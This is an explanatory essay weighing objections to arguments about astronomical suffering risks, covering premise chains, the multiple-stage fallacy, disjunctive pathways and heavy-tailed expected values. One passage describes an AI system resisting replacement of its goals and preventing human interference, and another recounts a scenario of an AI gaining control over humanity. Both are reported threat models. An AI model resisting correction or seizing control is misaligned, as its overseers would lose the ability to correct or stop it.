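# Epistemic objections to arguments from astronomical suffering

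## What the argument claims and how it is put together

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The idea comes from a small group of writers who worry that advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, could one day bring huge numbers of suffering beings into existence or give huge power to agents who do not mind making others suffer. They do not predict that this will happen, and some of them call it unlikely. They make what is called a scale argument, that an outcome this bad deserves great weight even at a low probability, and conclude that s-risks should count for a good deal in today's decisions. Critics doubt this reasoning, though they can agree that suffering on such a scale would be terrible.

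### What counts as an s-risk

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, counts a risk as an s-risk only if it is extreme in both scope, meaning how many beings the outcome affects, and severity, meaning how bad it is for each of them. He describes s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but far larger in scope, so factory farming itself does not qualify. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater than what exists now.

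The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, written by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in 2016, uses a different definition in its current version, edited in 2019. It requires suffering that is "significant relative to expected future suffering", so the comparison is with suffering one already expects and could influence, rather than with past suffering. The two definitions can disagree. A vast and mostly happy civilisation with a small share of miserable lives could contain more suffering than all of history, and would then meet the historical definition. It would meet the relative definition only if that misery were large compared with the other suffering the future seems likely to hold. The relative definition also has the awkward consequence that someone who grows more pessimistic about one scenario may have to stop counting smaller ones, although nothing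 about the smaller ones has changed.

The choice of definition affects how probable an s-risk looks. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, if only because there may be many more individuals. But in *‘S-risks’* it considers outcomes worse than human extinction, which is what many people mean by the term, very unlikely. Academics still use the historical definition. Knutsson (2025) quotes a version of it in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* and adds that a future with many fortunate lives alongside the horrible ones still counts if the severe suffering is vast.

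S-risks overlap with existential risks but are not the same. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An empty universe fits that definition but contains no suffering. A flourishing civilisation whose computers run on suffering processes would be an s-risk, even though humanity's potential would arguably be intact. Both examples come from *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017).

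Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by the mechanism that would produce them:

- Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, whether from sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or as part of an escalating conflict. An example is a malevolent dictator who uses advanced technology to torment a whole population.
- Incidental s-risks are by-products. An AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds in order to predict how people behave, and the simulated minds might suffer, though nobody wanted them to.
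- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might be starving and falling prey to one another on a great many planets.

The boundaries between the types are not always obvious. If humans carried wild animals to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental rather than natural, because a human project caused it. Baumann worries least about the natural type, since no observation so far suggests that animal life is common in the universe. Daniel thinks that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the problem. This makes the proponents' task easier, because they can describe suffering as a by-product of indifference without assuming malice, a motive that most people lack. Baumann calls all these examples "informed guesses", and the s-risks that nobody has thought of yet may outnumber them.

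### Where the idea comes from, and why AI is central to it

The discussion began when Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, asked what would happen to total suffering if humans or their successors settled space. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Tomasik listed several ways in which suffering could grow. Settlers might seed other planets with wildlife, scientists might simulate sentient creatures, and large AI systems might contain "suffering subroutines", software similar enough to the pain processes in a brain that it suffers too. Althaus and Gloor later proposed making these risks a priority, and complained that most discussion of the long-term future recognised only two endings, extinction and utopia. Daniel then gave a talk on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work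 out how to do the most good with limited resources. In the same year, Sotala and Gloor (2017) published *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* in a computing journal, and Baumann began a series of introductory texts that led to a book in 2022.

The literature is small, and most of it comes from two organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. They also read one another's drafts. Baumann (2017), for example, thanks Daniel and Althaus for comments on an introduction to the subject. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached the same view separately.

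S-risks do not strictly require AI. Spreading wild animals to other planets, for example, would not require intelligent machines or digital minds (computer systems that have experiences, if these are possible). But Baumann concedes in his FAQ that the examples often involve artificial minds. This is because programs can be copied, while animals need land, food and time to grow. If some programs can suffer, there could be far more sufferers than biology allows.

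DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, adds two further reasons, the power AI systems could gain and how long their effects could last. AI systems may solve problems that humans cannot, including those that stand in the way of settling space. They could then gain far more resources than any civilisation has had and use them for whatever goals they serve. They may also keep those goals. An AI system that judges every plan by its present goal will tend to reject plans to replace that goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. If such a system also defeated its rivals and prevented human interference, the conditions it set up could last for a very long time. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could help to prevent s-risks as well as cause them.

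### History as precedent and as yardstick

One way proponents use the past is as precedent. Baumann's introduction cites industrial warfare and factory farming, and 80,000 Hours adds slavery and the suffering of wild animals. Of these examples, factory farming matters most to the argument. Baumann observes that hardly anyone who buys cheap meat wants animals to suffer, yet the system produces suffering on a huge scale because the technology exists and the people who benefit are indifferent to the harm. Daniel makes the same point about most wars.

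The historical precedents are strong evidence for a mechanism that could produce astronomical suffering. People with power over other beings have tolerated great suffering when it was useful to them or did them little harm, and they tolerated slavery for many generations. But the precedents support only part of the argument, because they have no bearing on whether a computer can suffer or whether anyone will settle another planet. Slavery is also evidence against the argument, since governments almost everywhere eventually outlawed it.

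The argument also uses history as a baseline. An s-risk must vastly exceed all suffering so far, so it seems one should know how much suffering there has been. Nobody has measured it, and there is no agreement on a unit of suffering, on how to add a short agony to a long misery, or on which animals can suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* compares future suffering with the worst in history "that we know of", which is an honest qualification but leaves the size of the baseline unspecified.

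We can count lives, but the total depends on whose lives we include. Demographers usually estimate that roughly 10^11 (a hundred billion) humans have ever been born. DiGiovanni cites figures of at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. If the number rose steadily between those years, the total is about 2 trillion animals in fifty years, or about twenty times the number of humans in all of history. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that factory farming accounts for a large fraction of all suffering so far. Wild animals are far more numerous still. The amount meant by "all suffering on Earth so far" can therefore vary by many orders of magnitude depending on which beings are counted, and a scenario with far more suffering than human history may have only a modest amount compared with the history of animal life.

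### Credence and expected value

The scale argument uses two ideas from probability theory. The first is credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone equally willing to bet for or against rain tomorrow at even odds has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A credence is based on a person's judgment of the evidence and does not have to come from counting past cases, so people can have credences about events that have never happened, and two well-informed people can hold very different ones.

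The credence that several claims are all true is the credence in the first multiplied by the conditional credence in each later claim, which assumes that the earlier claims are true. If the credence in rain is 0.4, and the credence that a picnic will be called off if it rains is 0.5, then the credence that it rains and the picnic is called off is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Expected value is the sum of the sizes of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300. Nearly all owners of such houses will lose nothing and a few will lose everything, but for an insurer covering a hundred thousand of them, $300 per house is a very good guide to what it will pay out that year. An s-risk has no similar cases to average over, because there is only one future.

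Baumann's introduction gives the scale argument in just these terms. The seriousness of a risk is its scope times its probability. The scope of an s-risk would be far larger than that of present-day suffering, including factory farming and the suffering of wild animals. The probability is not negligible, for reasons that include the many separate ways in which an s-risk could come about. Therefore s-risks plausibly outweigh present-day suffering in expectation. (Baumann adds in a footnote that the scope need not be many orders of magnitude larger, a more modest position than the word "astronomical" suggests.)

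Daniel rejects a cruder version that is easy to mistake for this one: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The badness of s-risks would be no reason to work on them if their probability were zero or if nobody could do anything about them. Even a large amount of expected suffering would not settle what anyone should do, because that depends on how much of it an action would remove.

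### A running example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers, only to illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together. It is a premise chain, which is a list of claims that must all be true for a scenario to happen. The scenario here is an incidental s-risk involving digital minds.

| Premise | Credence, if all earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
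| Digital minds can suffer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People or AI systems make very many of them | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Many of them suffer severely | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| For a long time, nobody stops it | 0.2 | 0.009 |
| It spreads beyond Earth | 0.1 | 0.0009 |

The 0.2 in the fourth row applies to a world in which digital minds already exist in great numbers and many of them are suffering severely, so whatever might have prevented this earlier has already failed. It is therefore not a credence about humanity's general willingness to stop atrocities.

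The product, 0.0009, is about one chance in 1,100. Now suppose that if all five premises hold, the result is 10^20 suffering lives, and that if any of them fails the result is none. The expected number of suffering lives is

0.0009 × 10^20 = 9 × 10^16,

or about 900,000 times the number of humans ever born. As with the house, the expected number matches no actual outcome. In more than 99.9% of cases the scenario does not happen at all, and the whole of the 9 × 10^16 comes from the remaining sliver.

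The ratio also depends on the choice to compare with humans ever born. Compared with the roughly 2 trillion farmed animals, it falls from 900,000 to about 45,000. It is far smaller for insects. By a common estimate, about 10^19 of them are alive at any one time, so ten generations would match the full 10^20. Anyone who thinks that insects suffer severely would have to conclude that this scenario is not an s-risk on the historical definition.

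Critics raise five objections to calculations of this kind. The first is that the argument requires five speculative premises at once, and a sixth that nobody thought of would lower the product again. The second is that nobody counted the 10^20, and a different author might have written 10^15 or 10^30. Third, critics suspect that fictional scenes raise people's credences without adding evidence. Daniel opened the 2017 talk with one from the television series *Black Mirror*, while calling it virtually certain that the scene would never come true. The fourth objection is the lack of tests. Baumann concedes in the typology that there are no clear feedback loops to learn from, especially where a scenario has no comparable precedent. The fifth is to the multiplication itself, which turns a chance of less than one in a thousand into a number that dwarfs human history. Proponents have acknowledged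 this last worry. In late 2025 the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, an invitation to a fellowship on s-risks, listed among its open questions whether some of the more speculative scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, a case in which a huge promised or threatened outcome dominates a decision despite a minute probability.

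## Stacked premises and multiple pathways

A scenario that needs several things to be true is never more probable than the least probable of them, and is usually much less probable. Critics appeal to this rule when they complain that s-risk arguments stack premises. Someone whose credence that software can suffer is 0.1 cannot consistently give more than 0.1 to any scenario involving suffering software, however plausible the rest of it is. Their credence in the scenario must be lower still unless they are certain that the rest would hold if software can suffer.

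The losses compound quickly. In this table, the credence in each premise assumes that the earlier premises hold.

| Credence in each premise | Three premises | Six premises | Ten premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | one in a million | one in ten billion |

A scenario that requires six premises, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, has a probability of about one in four. How much this weakens the case for s-risks depends on whether those credences are right and on how many other scenarios could lead to astronomical suffering.

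### Two ways to get the product wrong

One error is to forget to multiply the probabilities of the premises. A reader who accepts each of six premises at 0.8 may give the whole argument a credence of roughly 0.8 too. Vivid detail makes this mistake easier to make. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that the opposite mistake, described below, may help to explain this one. A plausible link is that the steps of everyday plans are seldom independent. A student who has passed five exams will probably pass the sixth, so failing to multiply often does little harm in ordinary life.

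The opposite mistake is to multiply numbers that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him an even chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe how people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying.

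Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The credence in the fifth stage should be the credence one would have after seeing the first four succeed, and by then one would have learned a good deal about the world. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that six premises all depend on whether the people who hold power in the future are callous or caring, and that the two are equally likely. If they are callous, each premise has a probability of 0.9. If they are caring, each has 0.1. Seen from today, every premise has a credence of 0.5, and multiplying 0.5 by itself six times gives 1.6%. The correct figure is

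0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 0.27,

which is seventeen times as high. If the first premise comes true, that is already evidence of callousness, and it lifts the credence in the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The third then stands at 0.89.

Yudkowsky names two more errors. People may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so someone can make an outcome look unlikely just by adding stages. With two stages left, the markets implied probabilities of about 90% for the first and 80% for the second, and Yudkowsky says these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to cite.

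Both errors could affect the five-premise example in the previous section, where the product was 0.0009. Its last premise was that the digital minds spread beyond Earth. If computers on Earth could hold enough of them for an s-risk, that premise is unnecessary and the product rises to 0.009. And if all five credences were too low by a factor of 1.5, an error nobody could detect by looking at them, the product would be too low by a factor of 7.6. Credences that are too high compound in the same way, so a long chain of premises is an unreliable basis for either a large or a small estimate.

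The evidence that people often commit the multiple-stage fallacy is weak. Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it went wrong, and events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky grants that a low figure may have been reasonable at the start. A later encyclopedia-style entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, calls the fallacy "purported".

Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics, the freezing of bodies at death in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman defended the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), explaining that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he had given little weight to the worry that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would very likely have cheap computers. He thought a single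 chain was the right model because he saw only one serious route to revival. But he conceded that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and then believe them as fully as if they had happened, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses multiply estimates for successive stages all the time. To predict sales, a firm estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in the basket, and what share of those will pay. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But the firm can measure each share on past customers, and nobody can do that for the premises of an s-risk argument.

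A closer comparison comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Like the arguments about astronomical suffering, it relies on a chain of premises, in this case six. The company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their median answers in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' overall probability was 1%. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce a gap in this direction. But part of the gap may arise because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the six medians need not match what any one forecaster believes.

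A sensible precaution is to estimate the whole scenario directly as well as step by step, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ. The superforecasters in Carlsmith's survey were asked to make this comparison. The step-by-step estimate is still useful because it makes people say which step they doubt.

### The reply that there are many pathways

Proponents reply that their case does not depend on any one chain of premises. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls s-risks disjunctive, meaning that any one of several pathways would be enough to produce one. It argues that the risks from industrial animal farming and authoritarian control would remain even if digital minds turned out to be impossible. Baumann makes the same reply in the FAQ and concludes that only someone unusually optimistic about the future could rule out s-risks entirely.

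The logic is sound, and it applies the same rule as before to the good outcome. If there are ten independent pathways with a probability of 1% each, a future without s-risks must avoid all ten. The probability of that is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves 9.6% for at least one s-risk. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli raised a related worry about the framing of Carlsmith's report. Asking what must happen for a catastrophe to occur may lead readers to lower estimates than asking what must happen for the world to become safe. The two questions have the same answer if the conditional probabilities are correct, but people's seldom are.

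The figure of 9.6% assumes that the pathways are independent. Suppose instead that all ten need the same premise, which has a probability of 10%, and are otherwise independent. Each pathway still has an overall probability of 1%, so it must have a probability of 10% if the premise holds. The probability that at least one pathway happens is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, if the premise holds, and 6.5% overall. A less probable shared premise lowers the total further.

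| How the ten pathways are related | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% |
| All need one premise with a probability of 0.1 | 6.5% |
| All need one premise with a probability of 0.02 | 2.0% |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% |

A shared premise with a probability of 0.1 lowers the total by only about a third, which is less than critics might expect. However, the total can never exceed the probability of the shared premise, however many pathways are added. The total is also more fragile, because in the second row there is a 90% chance that all ten pathways fail together.

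However, dependence does not necessarily reduce expected suffering. The expected number of pathways that come about is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in every row of the table. If each pathway adds its own suffering, the expected total is also the same in every row, and dependence only concentrates it in fewer and worse futures. Showing that the pathways share premises therefore weakens the claim that some s-risk is fairly likely, but not a calculation that adds up the expected suffering from each pathway. To weaken that calculation too, a critic would have to show that some of the ten are the same pathway under different names and so are counted more than once.

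This kind of double counting is one way to exaggerate a disjunctive case. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum writer TFD describes another, which mirrors the mistake that Yudkowsky described. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many pathways and then combines them will get a total far too high. People reluctant to go below 1% will give 1% to a pathway that deserves 0.1%, and ten such pathways then come to 9.6% instead of 1%. A hundred pathways at 1% would come to 63%. TFD observes that people rarely do this calculation and just say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives no probability for any pathway and says that nobody can calculate a precise figure for the whole, so its readers cannot check for this error.

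### What the pathways share

Many of the pathways in the literature depend on computers coming to run minds that can suffer, on Earth's inhabitants or their machines settling space, or on both. The table sorts five common examples by what happens to them if one of these developments never occurs.

| Pathway | If digital minds cannot suffer | If nobody settles space |
|---|---|---|
| Software that suffers while it works or inside simulations | Fails | Survives, within the limits of Earth's energy and hardware |
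| Factory farming for a population spread over many planets | Survives | Continues on Earth only |
| Wild animals carried to other planets | Survives | Fails |
| A cruel dictatorship that nobody can remove | Survives, with human or animal victims | Continues on Earth only |
| AI systems that cause suffering out of vengefulness or to get their way | Survives, with human or animal victims | Continues on Earth only |

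The Center for Reducing Suffering is therefore right that one false premise does not rule out every pathway. Four of the five remain possible if digital minds cannot suffer, and four if nobody settles space. But a pathway that remains possible can still involve too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

By the estimate in the previous section, people have killed about 2 trillion farmed land animals since 1970. If "vastly exceeding" means a hundred times as much, factory farming that never leaves Earth would have to kill 200 trillion animals, which would take almost 3,000 years at the 2020 rate of 70 billion a year. This baseline counts only farmed animals, and it would take much longer if the baseline also included the wild animals of the past.

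A dictatorship confined to Earth has a similar difficulty. With ten billion subjects who live for eighty years each, it would need about 80,000 years to rule over a hundred times as many people as have ever been born. If it made its average subject suffer a hundred times as much as the average person in history, 800 years would be enough. Nobody knows whether that much suffering is possible across a whole population, but a pathway on Earth with purely biological victims could in principle qualify, at least if the baseline is human suffering.

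If either digital minds or space settlement is ruled out, most of the remaining probability of an s-risk depends on the other, and in the case of settlement, on settlers bringing animals or other sentient creatures with them. Suppose, for illustration, that suffering digital minds have a probability of 50%, large-scale space settlement has a probability of 30%, and the two are independent. The probability of at least one is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. If digital minds are impossible, it drops to 30%. Both figures are upper limits on the probability of an s-risk from these sources, since neither development would be an s-risk by itself.

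The two developments are probably not independent, because advances in AI could bring both closer. DiGiovanni suggests that AI could also enable lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed so firmly that later generations cannot undo them. All three would become less likely together if AI progress stopped for good, and more likely together if it continued far enough.

Most of the pathways share a third premise, that the suffering is locked in or at least neglected for a long time. Wild animals on another planet could keep reproducing without help, but factory farms and dictatorships need people or machines to run them. Reformers who ended them after a century would usually have prevented an s-risk. Digital minds are a partial exception, because they might run so fast and in such numbers that even a short period would be enough for an s-risk.

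### Familiar mechanisms and unforeseen pathways

The Center for Reducing Suffering's second reply is that an s-risk would be new only in scale. The Center expects cruelty, indifference and natural processes to keep causing suffering, as they have in the past, while technology creates new ways to cause it and population growth increases the number of victims.

This reply strengthens only some of the premises in a chain. In the five-premise example, history bears mainly on the third and fourth premises, that many digital minds suffer severely (credence 0.3) and that for a long time nobody stops it (credence 0.2). If the history of slavery and factory farming made someone completely certain of both, the product would rise from 0.0009 to 0.015. History cannot raise it much further, because it has little bearing on the other three premises.

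The reply is also in tension with the claim of many separate pathways, because the more a proponent relies on one familiar mechanism, the less independent the pathways are. If indifference to the suffering of powerless beings is behind factory farming, the neglect of wild animals and the mistreatment of digital minds, then all three share a premise. A lasting change in moral attitudes would make all three less likely, and a lasting failure to change would make them more likely.

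Baumann's last point in reply is that nobody can list all the pathways. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that some of the missing ones may depend on technologies that do not exist yet, and that people a century ago could not have pictured a city destroyed by a nuclear bomb. Leaving out a pathway can only make the total too low, so it is right to adjust the estimate upward for this. But future people may also find ways to detect and prevent suffering that nobody can describe today, and these would lower the probability of the listed pathways. Most unforeseen pathways would also probably need digital minds or space settlement to produce an enormous amount of suffering, so they add less to the total than independent risks would.

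Proponents can reply that the premise-stacking objection also applies to detailed visions of a wonderful future. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that a utopian future needs many desirable conditions to hold together, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. Still, a low probability of utopia does not make an s-risk likely, since most futures could involve neither. DiGiovanni also concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

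### Vinding's critique of runaway growth

Magnus Vinding shares the aim of reducing suffering, but in 2018 he published *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a long attack on the pathway that many proponents put first. It goes paragraph by paragraph through an essay in which Gloor argued that an AI system might improve itself very quickly, gain control over humanity and settle space in pursuit of its goal, and that this could create vast amounts of suffering. Gloor remarked that such rapid self-improvement could not be ruled out. Vinding replies that the same "can be said of virtually everything".

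Vinding mainly argues that Gloor's essay conflates two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the general ability to achieve goals. The second also requires energy, raw materials, transport and factories. A team of brilliant digital researchers could not make miners dig or ships sail much faster. Most machines and power sources already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only a couple of times more. Vinding adds that engineers were already using their best computers to design better ones, and that economic growth had slightly declined even though computing power had grown exponentially for decades.

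Vinding treats Gloor's argument as eight conditional steps and supposes that Gloor would give each a probability between 0.93 and 0.99, for a product of 0.77. Vinding's own figures run from 0.01 to 0.4, and their product is about 0.00000004, smaller by a factor of about twenty million. For comparison, eight steps at 0.75 would give 0.1, and eight at 0.5 would give 0.004. Vinding calls the particular numbers more or less random, but says that their range roughly reflects what each of them believes. His product is too low if he didn't raise each probability enough when assuming that the earlier steps were true, but only an enormous error of this kind would close the gap. The two disagree mostly about the premises themselves, and above all about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world.

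Vinding thought that humans with advanced tools were more likely to settle space than a rogue AI system was, and that every kind of suffering Gloor feared could also occur if humans did so. He therefore did not conclude that s-risks are negligible. His critique lowers the probability of the rogue AI pathway and raises the importance of the human one, much as the disjunctive reply suggests. It also makes space settlement an even more central shared premise.

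A follow-up, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding, 2021), cited long-range forecasts of slowing growth and signs that computer hardware was improving more slowly. Vinding rejected the idea that scenarios of explosive growth deserve more credence because more would be at stake in them. He argued that high stakes may be a reason to prepare for a scenario but are not evidence that it will happen.

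AI progress by late 2026 has made much of what Vinding wrote about cognitive ability out of date, but not yet what he wrote about growth. In 2018 he listed meaningful conversation among the things computers could not do, and language models now do it routinely. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. The economy has changed much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*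 (2026) summarises the argument of the economist Charles Jones, who accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

Slow economic growth so far is weak evidence about AI systems that could run mines, factories and laboratories without people. It is also relevant to only some of the pathways. Vinding himself noted in 2021 that values could become locked in while the economy grew slowly, and a dictatorship could use AI to make itself permanent without explosive growth.

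## How the estimated size of the outcome drives the result

The five-premise example multiplied a probability of 0.0009 by 10^20 suffering lives, for an expected 9 × 10^16. Someone who thinks the scenario would involve 10^12 lives gets 9 × 10^8 instead, which is less than one per cent of the number of humans ever born. The estimate falls by a factor of 100 million, although every premise is as credible as before. To get the same drop by disputing the premises, a critic would have to divide each of the five credences by about 40, lowering the credence that digital minds can suffer, for instance, from 0.5 to 0.0125. Even in Vinding's unusually wide dispute with Gloor over self-improving AI, the two products differed by a smaller factor, about twenty million.

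The probability also cannot exceed 1, so even a proponent who became certain of all five premises could raise it from 0.0009 by a factor of only about 1,100. The estimated size of the outcome is limited only by physics. The definition of an s-risk implies a minimum size but no maximum. An outcome involving 10^12 lives would hardly qualify, because people have killed about twice that many farmed animals since 1970.

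Estimates of the number of future lives usually multiply the lives a region could support per century by the number of centuries. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects several such estimates. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, consider 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, 10^27 if it fills the solar system and 10^36 if it fills the Milky Way. These figures count human lives, most of which might be happy, so a proponent who uses them still has to estimate what share would suffer. The choice of region changes the result by up to 22 orders of magnitude, so that share would have to be very small to matter as much.

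### Why ignorance raises the estimate

The size of an s-risk is a product of uncertain factors, such as the number of settled places, the number of minds in each, the share of those minds that suffer and how long the suffering lasts. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. The logarithm of the size therefore tends towards a normal distribution, which means the size itself tends towards a lognormal distribution.

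Such a curve is symmetrical in orders of magnitude. An outcome a thousand times larger than the median is as likely as one a thousand times smaller. But the larger outcome adds 999 times the median to the total, and the smaller one takes away less than one times the median, so the mean ends up above the median. The exact relation is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, a measure of how wide the uncertainty is.

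Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the size lies within a range of ten orders of magnitude. On the natural logarithmic scale, that range is 23.03 wide, and the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation, σ, is therefore 23.03 / 3.29, or about 7, and the mean is e^24.5, or about 4 × 10^10, times the median. This ratio grows very quickly as the range widens.

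| Width of the 90% range | σ | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 6,800 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6 million |
| 10 | 7.0 | 40 billion |

When two forecasters have the same median estimate, the one who knows less can have a much higher expected value. With a median of 10^12 lives, a forecaster whose 90% range spans four orders of magnitude expects 5 × 10^13 lives. One whose range spans ten expects 4 × 10^22, almost a billion times as many, solely because of the greater uncertainty.

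The arithmetic is correct. The second forecaster does assign more probability to enormous outcomes, and further research would probably lower the estimate but might, in rare cases, raise it enormously. The problem is how rare those cases are. With σ at 7, the true size exceeds the mean in only about one case in 4,300. Half of the mean comes from outcomes more than 21 orders of magnitude above the median, which have a combined probability of about one in a trillion. With a median of 10^20 lives, those outcomes would exceed 10^41 lives, far more than the 10^36 that Greaves and MacAskill give for a full Milky Way. Capping outcomes at 10^36 lives lowers the ratio of mean to median from 40 billion to about 2.5 billion.

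When a forecaster states only a 90% range, the shape of the lognormal curve determines the probabilities of far more extreme outcomes, such as those with a chance of one in a trillion. If the forecaster instead spread the credence evenly across the orders of magnitude and ruled out anything more than slightly outside the range, the 90% range would be the same but the mean would be only about 14,000 times the median. The choice between these two curves changes the mean by a factor of three million, and nobody has evidence about which is right at such extremes. A critic can therefore accept the range and still reject the mean, or shrink it towards some prior expectation.

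The same gap appears in results from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation lasts. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) drew a published estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million. In 30% of the draws, the expected number was below one, which would mean that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy.

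Sandberg and colleagues also give a toy example in which uncertainty does not raise the mean. Nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Their averages of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 inhabited ones. Accounting for the uncertainty leaves that expected number at 100 but raises the chance of an empty galaxy from practically nothing to 21%. The product of independent factors is the correct mean if each factor is already an average, but it is far too low if each is a middling best guess. If an author gives an estimate of 10^20 without saying which kind of factor went into it, the expected value remains uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

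### Do worst cases dominate?

If the mean depends on extreme outcomes, people who want to reduce suffering might do best to focus almost entirely on those outcomes. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain and asks what share of the expected total comes from the worst few. Worst cases might be said to dominate if the worst 1% of futures account for more than 50% of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%. He also uses the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It would be 0 if all futures contained the same amount of suffering and would approach 1 if nearly all of it were in a tiny fraction of them. Baumann suggests a threshold of 0.75 and mentions for comparison that global income has a coefficient between 0.61 and 0.68.

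For a lognormal distribution, the coefficient depends only on σ. It is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. The table also gives the share of the worst 1% for the same distribution.

| σ | Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom | Gini coefficient | Share due to the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 720 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 4.2 | 1 million | 0.997 | 97% |
| 7 | 10 billion | above 0.999 | nearly all |

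The thresholds give different results. At a σ of 2, the worst cases dominate by the Gini test, but the worst 1% still account for well under half of the total.

Baumann then asks whether extremes dominate in more familiar areas. The evidence is strongest for war, where casualties follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme values contribute much or most of the average. Damage from natural disasters often looks similar, but people do not organise their lives around an earthquake that might kill half the population. Police forces spend a significant part of their budgets on the worst crimes but still investigate lesser ones. Baumann concludes that common sense only moderately supports focusing on worst cases.

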